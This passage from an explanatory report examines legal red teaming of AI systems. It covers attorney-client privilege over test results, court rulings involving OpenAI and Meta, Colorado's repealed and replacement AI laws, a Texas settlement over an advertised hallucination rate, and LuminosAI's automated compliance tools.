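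The paper also warns that companies can overcorrect and end up with a chatbot that gives only stock answers. It calls red teaming "risk reduction, not risk elimination", but gives no failure rates from before and after the firm's work, so readers have to trust a firm that sells the service on how much the risk fell. The paper also found that lawyers were better than automated tools at drawing out subtle legal problems. That comparison dates from mid-2025 and needs repeating because AI models have improved so much since then. DLA Piper was already building AI agents to multiply its lawyers' prompts, and LuminosAI also sells automated testing.

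Independent researchers have been more sceptical. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, asked whether the practice was a silver bullet or "security theater", and found that it was still unclear what red-teaming means and what part it can play in regulation. Majumdar and colleagues argue that most AI red teams look for flaws in a model and neglect the people, software and institutions around it. They want a red team to ask, at the very start of a project, whether it needs AI at all. They also warn that testing is only for show unless somebody tracks the problems and checks the fixes.

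Luminos.Law's approach addresses part of this criticism. Majumdar and colleagues complain that many red teamers know little law, but this was never true of the firm. Testing a chatbot against its own privacy policy also looks beyond the model. But the list of degradation objectives assumes that someone has already decided to use the system.

*Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), based on 26 interviews and observation of three public events, raises the questions of whose interests red teaming protects and who decides what counts as bad behaviour. In the firm's method, the client decides this with help from its lawyers. The guide's list of people to consult includes procurement staff but not the people the system might harm.

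### The argument for privilege

Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke, three members of the firm, point out in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems* that good testing leaves a written record. If the restaurant chain's testers report the location fault in March, the chain launches the chatbot unchanged in April, and customers sue in June, the March report is evidence that the chain knew about the fault. A company that foresees this has a reason to write less down, contrary to Burt's advice.

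Attorney-client privilege might solve the problem, because it protects confidential communications made to obtain or give legal advice. A court would first ask why the chain ran the test. Most courts use a primary-purpose standard, which protects a communication only if the legal reasons for it outweigh the business reasons. The chain would have a good claim if its lawyers ordered the test to find out whether the chatbot broke privacy law, but a poor one if it wanted to know whether the chatbot worked, even if it had copied a lawyer into every email.

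Eichen and colleagues therefore recommend two separate tracks, one for business testing and one for legal risks, with the second under outside lawyers. The legal track should have its own testers, an engagement letter stating its legal purpose, and reports that connect each finding to a law. They model this on the investigation of a data breach at the retailer Target, in which Verizon had one team working for credit card companies and another helping Target's lawyers. In October 2015, a magistrate judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota privately reviewed a sample of the disputed documents and let Target withhold most of them.

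The order is less reassuring for companies than that summary suggests. Target had to hand over emails in which its chief executive updated the board, because the emails concerned business and not legal advice. The judge limited his ruling to the documents he had read. Target could also rely on the work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation, because it was already facing lawsuits. A company testing a chatbot before launch usually faces no lawsuit over it.

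The judge protected some of the emails, noting that the plaintiffs could learn how the breach happened from Target's other evidence, including the report by Verizon's other team. A company that copies Target's approach will also have a business test that opponents can obtain, and that test may well reveal the same faults.

Courts have also rejected weaker versions of the arrangement. Capital One had to surrender a breach report it had given to four regulators and more than 50 employees, as Armstrong Teasdale's *Cybersecurity Incident Reports and Lessons Learned From Recent Court Decisions* explains. Clark Hill, a law firm that had been hacked, claimed to have run two tracks, but its second consultant had replaced the first after two days. The court concluded that the firm would have produced "substantially the same" document in the normal course of business, according to Business Law Today's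 *Wengui v. Clark Hill*. According to Baker McKenzie's *Protecting Privilege Over Forensic Incident Reports in Data Breach Cases* (2021), the case is consistent with Target, since a genuine second track would still be strong evidence. That seems right, but a company would have to pay for two sets of tests.

A court may find that a company has waived privilege over a report if it chooses to show the report to a regulator or circulates it too widely among its own staff. Releasing a favourable summary can expose the full report and related documents. Eichen and colleagues think the safest course is to disclose nothing, or as little as possible in very general terms, and to give the findings only to employees who need them.

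Privilege never covers the underlying facts. A customer's lawyer can ask an engineer under oath whether the chatbot reveals locations, and the engineer must answer even if they learned this only from a privileged report. The authors thought courts would probably protect properly managed legal red teaming, but added that "there are no guarantees" and that no court had directly ruled on the question.

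### Rulings since

No court appears to have settled the question since, but judges have ruled on related ones. In October 2025 a magistrate judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to hand over most of a disputed set of internal messages about training data and the deletion of pirated books because they were not legal advice, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025). The ruling supports the firm's warning that a conversation isn't privileged just because it concerns a legal topic.

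The same judge later ordered OpenAI to produce its in-house lawyers' messages about the deletion. Mealey's *Magistrate Judge Orders OpenAI To Produce Dataset-Deletion Communications* (2025) reports that she held the company had waived privilege by changing its explanation and by putting its state of mind at issue. But at a hearing in January 2026, the district judge reviewing the order said privilege might protect the messages, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026).

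Eichen and colleagues do not discuss the crime-fraud exception, which removes privilege from legal advice that helps a client commit a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. In October 2025, in litigation over Meta's research on teenagers, the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* applied the exception to documents in which Meta's researchers described lawyers telling them to "remove", "block" or "limit" findings. The judge found probable cause, not proof, of misconduct. In July 2026 the D.C. Court of Appeals refused to set the discovery orders aside, as MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026) reports.

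Federal judges in California reached the opposite conclusion. *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026) reports that one judge found the crime-fraud exception did not apply to certain documents about Meta's research on young users. In June a magistrate judge again rejected the exception but ordered Meta to produce other versions of a disputed slide deck, according to *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (Daily Journal, 2026). Courts may disagree about when the exception applies, but a lawyer who directs a red team is clearly safer advising on a bad result than telling testers to delete it.

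The judge in the D.C. case also held that Meta did not waive privilege by publicly denying that it had buried its research, because the statements revealed no legal advice and Meta had not made them to gain an advantage in litigation. If other courts agree, a company can say more in public about its testing than Eichen and colleagues recommend.

Their worry that test results could be used as evidence was realistic. Damon McCoy, an expert witness for New Mexico in its case against Meta, cited internal tests in which the company's chatbots broke content policies up to 67% of the time, according to NYU's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. The jury imposed $375 million in penalties, or $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations, but the evidence concerned Meta's platforms in general, according to the *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026)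 of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court. It is therefore impossible to tell how much the chatbot tests contributed to the penalties.

### Candour and public scrutiny

The best argument for secrecy is that people look harder for faults when an opponent will not read their notes. LCJ's *Misapplying the Crime-Fraud Exception Threatens the Attorney-Client Privilege* makes a similar argument, that corporations rely on candid assessments of legal risk. Companies also fear that outsiders will distort their findings. A Meta analyst told a Tennessee jury that people had "misinterpreted and misrepresented" leaked research, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*.

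The closest research, however, is critical of lawyers' role in responding to cyberattacks. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed security teams, lawyers, investigators and insurers. They concluded that lawyers often damage their clients' long-term security by restricting what investigators write down, as Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022) reports. This may be less of a problem in red teaming, because a planned test is calmer than a breach and Luminos.Law wanted thorough records. But Burt wanted the records to help engineers understand the results, while the privilege advice limits who may read them. Lenders that keep bias test results from their modelers already have this problem.

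Executives can also be unaware of problems. In a federal trial in California, Instagram's chief executive learned that, to reduce his legal exposure, company lawyers had removed data from a teen-safety presentation before he saw it. "This is all news to me," he said, according to Law360's *'News To Me': Instagram CEO Unaware Its Attys Deleted Data*. Lawfare's *What’s Good for Litigation Isn’t Necessarily Good for Cybersecurity* argues that Congress should replace this use of lawyers with a new privilege to encourage thorough breach investigations. A similar rule for AI testing would help companies be candid with their own engineers, but it would not by itself give the public any information.

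*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists public trust as one of the aims of red teaming, alongside finding new risks and testing safeguards. But Eichen and colleagues advise companies that disclose anything to leave out specific findings, results and conclusions, and this omission would give outsiders nothing to check.

Some laws leave companies less choice. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish bias audit results, and the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing. To show that regulators expect red teaming, Eichen and colleagues cited President Biden's executive order on AI, which made developers of certain powerful models report red-team results to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so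 it no longer supports that point, but their privilege analysis didn't depend on it. A company can put legally required tests on its business track and keep only its lawyers' advice confidential, but plaintiffs can then obtain the results most useful to the public.

Keeping red team results confidential can also prevent a company from using a legal defence. DLA Piper's 2025 paper notes that Colorado's AI Act offered a defence to companies that discover a violation through red teaming and fix it. To use such a defence, a company would have to show what its red team found and when. Eichen and colleagues warn that courts do not let a party rely on privileged material to support its case while using privilege to keep the other side from examining it.

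## What did the firm and its successors say about AI laws, and how has it held up?

Colorado's defence was part of a kind of AI law that Burt had told companies to expect. In April 2021, nine days after the European Commission proposed its AI Act, he published an article in the *Harvard Business Review* on coming regulation. Monitaur, which sells AI governance software, briefly summarised it in *New AI Regulations Are Coming. Is Your Organization Ready?* (2021). Regulators' proposals varied a lot, but Burt thought any impact assessment would essentially require a company to document the risks each AI system creates and describe what it had done about each of them. He also expected repeated reviews, with more rigour for riskier systems, at a time when most companies audited only once. Changing that would take a thorough overhaul, so he wanted companies to start before the laws were final.

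Some AI laws have turned out differently. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post 12 details about their training data on their websites, but it doesn't require a risk assessment. Leong was among the lawyers who commented on it for Cybersecurity Law Report's *Deciphering California’s Pioneering Mandate for an AI Nutrition Label* in October 2024, which covers the law's benefits and shortcomings for companies that use models built by others. Those companies have the most to gain because their red teams could check a list of datasets for material the company wants to avoid, instead of guessing from the model's output.

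The law took effect on 1 January 2026, but it is weak. It asks only for "high-level" information, does not define that term, and has no compliance mechanism, according to Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025). A developer might write that its data came from "publicly available web pages" and claim to have complied.

### A hallucination rate in Texas

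LuminosAI, the software company, has written more about old laws than new ones. Its main example, in *A Landmark Case in Texas on GenAI Accuracy* (2025), is Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that makes medical AI tools. Pieces advertised a "critical/severe hallucination rate" below 0.001%, or fewer than one serious fabrication in 100,000. The Texas attorney general investigated the claim as a possible violation of the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, and the company settled in September 2024. Holland & Knight (2024) called the settlement the first of its kind.

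The advertised rate would have been very hard to prove. To be 95% confident of it, Pieces would have needed experts to check about 300,000 outputs and find no serious errors.

Under the five-year settlement, Pieces must explain how it calculates any performance figure it advertises or have an independent auditor verify the claim. It must also tell customers about known or foreseeable risks. When LuminosAI returned to the case in *Old Laws Still Apply* (2026), it made these terms sound stricter by presenting outside verification as the only option. It also told companies outside Texas that the case applied to them, although a settlement legally binds only the parties and no court decided whether Pieces had broken the law. LuminosAI suggested that Pieces settled quickly because it had little evidence to defend itself with, which is possible, but companies also settle to avoid the cost of fighting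 a state.

The main argument still holds. Other states also have consumer protection laws, and attorneys general don't need an AI statute to use them. *Texas AG’s Landmark AI Settlement*, by McDermott Will & Emery lawyers with no stake in LuminosAI, makes the same point.

### The attempt to block state AI laws

In May 2025 the U.S. House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Burt (2025), in *Understanding the "Big Beautiful Bill's" Impact on AI Liabilities*, called this a "huge, huge setback" for state regulation but thought it would matter less than it seemed, because federal laws on discrimination and deceptive business practices would still apply to AI, as would state laws that don't single out AI. If a shop replaces a salesman with an AI agent, the usual rules against lying to customers still apply. Burt wrote that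 agents "are subject to all the laws". This wording is imprecise, since the law binds the shop and not its software, but the practical advice to the shop's lawyers would be the same.

This reading was never tested because the Senate removed the ban before President Trump signed the bill on 4 July, as McDermott Will & Schulte's *No state AI law moratorium in One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025) reports. The administration then tried other approaches. A December 2025 executive order set up an AI Litigation Task Force, and a national legislative framework followed in March 2026, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*.

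### A growing burden?

LuminosAI had predicted that states would make up for federal inaction. In *Why the Compliance Burden on AI Is Increasing* (March 2025), it claimed that the burden was growing, "particularly in the area of bias testing". It cited New York City's Local Law 144, California's planned rules on automated decisions, and fines under the EU's AI Act of up to 7% of global revenue. The 7% maximum applies only to practices that the EU bans, and the limit for most other breaches is 3%.

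The number of AI laws has grown. California has finished its rules, which take effect on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Since October 2026, employers in Connecticut have had to disclose in their official layoff notices whether AI played a part (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). In a single session, Colorado passed laws on chatbots used by minors, health insurers' use of AI to review treatment, and AI in psychotherapy (Vivek, 2026, *Summary of Legislation*).

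The prediction has held up worst on bias testing. In that same session, Colorado repealed the state law closest to what Burt had described in 2021.

### Colorado changes its mind

The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) required companies to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in important decisions, such as hiring and lending. If a company had a risk management programme, completed an impact assessment and reviewed each system annually, among other steps, the law presumed that it had used reasonable care unless an opponent proved otherwise. The programme Burt recommended would therefore have given a company some legal protection.

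The law was due to take effect in February 2026. Legislators could not agree on how to change it and postponed it to 30 June, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* explains. On 9 April Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing that the act was too vague, interfered with interstate commerce, and violated the rights to free speech and equal protection. The Justice Department joined on xAI's side, alleging that a state violates equal protection when it makes AI companies prevent unintentional disparate impact. xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado then all asked for a pause. A magistrate judge suspended enforcement on 27 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

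In May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*. For an employer that uses hiring software, the main changes are these:

| Obligation | 2024 act | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Yes | No |
| Run a risk management programme | Yes | No |
| Complete impact assessments and annual reviews | Yes | No |
| Report discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | No |
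| Tell applicants about the software | Yes | Yes |
| Offer human review of a rejection | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |

Suppose the software passes 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women. Under the 2024 act, the employer's annual review should have found the gap, and the employer would have had to report it if it amounted to discrimination. Under SB 26-189, the employer must send all 98 rejected applicants a plain explanation of the software's role within 30 days. The employer must also tell them how to correct their data and ask for human review, and keep records for three years, but it never has to compare the men's results with the women's.

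The rejected women could still sue. SB 26-189 preserves existing discrimination, consumer protection and product liability law, and states twice that complying with it is no defence under any other law. It divides fault for discrimination between the employer and the software's developer, and voids contract terms that would shield either from liability for its share. The explanations might encourage lawsuits, because applicants who would have blamed a recruiter will learn that software helped reject them.

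The state is unlikely to enforce the new law aggressively. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for it, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time employee. The attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a fixable violation. He has also promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, according to Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026).

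Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, wanted a binding delay of at least 12 months instead, and complained that the state had not estimated what compliance would cost. Consumer groups including EPIC asked for stronger rules. The new law starts on 1 January 2027, but the pause xAI won also covers any replacement for the 2024 act, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). Mills reported that the pause was still in force in October.

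### Was it worth preparing early?

Colorado doesn't require the full programme that a company might have built for the June deadline, so a company that waited has lost nothing under this law. The Chambers guide, written by Colorado lawyers, still recommends the 2024 act as a roadmap for companies that want to go beyond the minimum, and warns against putting off a compliance strategy. But the act's history is a good reason to wait, at least until a legislature has stopped rewriting its bill.

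LuminosAI had already published the best reply in its articles on Texas, which is that existing law applies whatever happens to AI statutes. This is true, but it is a much stronger argument for testing than for programmes. Discrimination law is about whether the hiring software treats women unfairly. An employer is better off under any of these laws if it tests the software and fixes the gap. A thick policy manual doesn't give the same advantage if the tool is untested. The 2024 act at least rewarded having the manual, but its replacement drops both the presumption of reasonable care and the defence for companies that found and fixed their own violations.

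Burt's advice therefore holds up best for systems that make decisions about people, where the duty not to discriminate is decades old and testing can find real faults. The advice is weakest as a reason to prepare documents for a particular bill.

The Justice Department's argument could weaken even arguments that rely on older laws. If it is unconstitutional to make AI companies prevent unintentional disparate impact, a court might also question older disparate impact rules, which apply to people and software alike. No court has ruled on this in the Colorado case. Laws against intentional discrimination and false advertising would survive either way.

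LuminosAI was slow to address the change. *Navigating the Global AI Regulatory Storm*, an employee's article published on 12 March 2026, lists Colorado among the states whose laws make the burden "unmanageable". Colorado cut that burden in May, but in June this was still the newest article in LuminosAI's *Resource Center*.

### The case for automating legal review

LuminosAI sells a way to do this work with fewer lawyers. Burt (2025) wrote in *Announcing the ZwillGen Law Library*, "There are too many AI systems and not enough lawyers." He argued that if lawyers reviewed every system by hand, companies would have to choose between obeying the law and using AI.

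If a company has 400 uses of AI and a lawyer needs ten hours to review each, the reviews will take 4,000 hours, or about two lawyers working full time for a year. The first reviews will be out of date before the lawyers finish. If software can safely clear 300 of the uses as low-risk, the lawyers need only 1,000 hours and can spend them on the systems most likely to do harm.

Academics have made similar arguments. Marino and Lane (2026) argue in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* that traditional methods cannot bring AI systems into compliance at the necessary speed and scale, but add that researchers have yet to specify exactly how algorithms would do so. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect future AI to perform many compliance tasks cheaply and without supervision. This forecast about AI in general does not establish that any product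 now on sale works.

In July 2025, LuminosAI launched the ZwillGen Law Library, a set of risk assessment forms inside its software. ZwillGen lawyers who work on AI write the forms and update them when laws change. The forms cover state AI acts, the EU's AI Act, general-purpose chatbots, bias testing and the removal of identifying details from data. A customer's staff fill in a form for each system, and the form can include LuminosAI's bias tests. The software identifies low-risk systems before any lawyer looks at them, and flags the others for the customer's lawyers or for ZwillGen.

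With the Automated AI Governance Package of March 2026, ZwillGen's lawyers also write a client's AI policies, vendor screening and incident response plans, which LuminosAI's software puts into operation. Leong said in ZwillGen's announcement (2026) that the assessment and documentation required by current legislation made it hard to comply at the speed companies were adopting AI. Two months later, Colorado stopped requiring much of that documentation. This reduced the need for such a product, but changing requirements may also give companies a reason to pay someone to keep their forms up to date.

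LuminosAI has also been trying to automate the testing of generative AI. In 2024 IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described a prototype called Judicial AI. It turned legal requirements into a "constitution" and used it to train an AI "judge" that checked another system's output. In February 2026 LuminosAI launched Lighthouse, which automatically tests generative AI and AI agents for legal liabilities.

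Burt also promised that lawyers could assert privilege over every step of an assessment in the Law Library. A court may reject that claim for a form that every employee must complete before using a new tool, because it looks like ordinary business paperwork. The claim is more plausible for the few systems that a lawyer goes on to examine.

### Do the tools work?

Any screening system's weak point is the risky cases it clears. If 60 of the company's 400 systems need a lawyer and the software misses 5% of them, three risky systems go into use with a record showing that they passed. The software also relies on answers from staff who want approval, and many employers in New York had already found reasons why a bias law didn't cover their tools. To measure the error rate, lawyers could review a random sample of cleared systems without knowing the software's result. Neither launch announcement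 reports such a test.

The announcements make claims about speed, which don't show whether the reviews reach the right answer. Burt wrote in 2025 that the Law Library cut reviews from weeks or months to "days or even hours", and by March 2026 the company was promising "minutes".

The praise for LuminosAI comes mostly from people who have a reason to praise it. ZwillGen disclosed in its March 2026 announcement that one of its affiliates is an investor in LuminosAI. ZwillGen can also earn money by writing the software's forms and by examining the systems they flag, if clients hire it to. The disclosure is to its credit, but a client should not treat the firm's recommendation as independent. In M13's *Meet LuminosAI*, a partner at the venture capital firm says the software lets legal teams review AI at scale without slowing innovation, but no test supports the claim. LuminosAI also advertises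 recognition in a report by the analyst firm Gartner, but that doesn't show how often the software clears a system it should have flagged.
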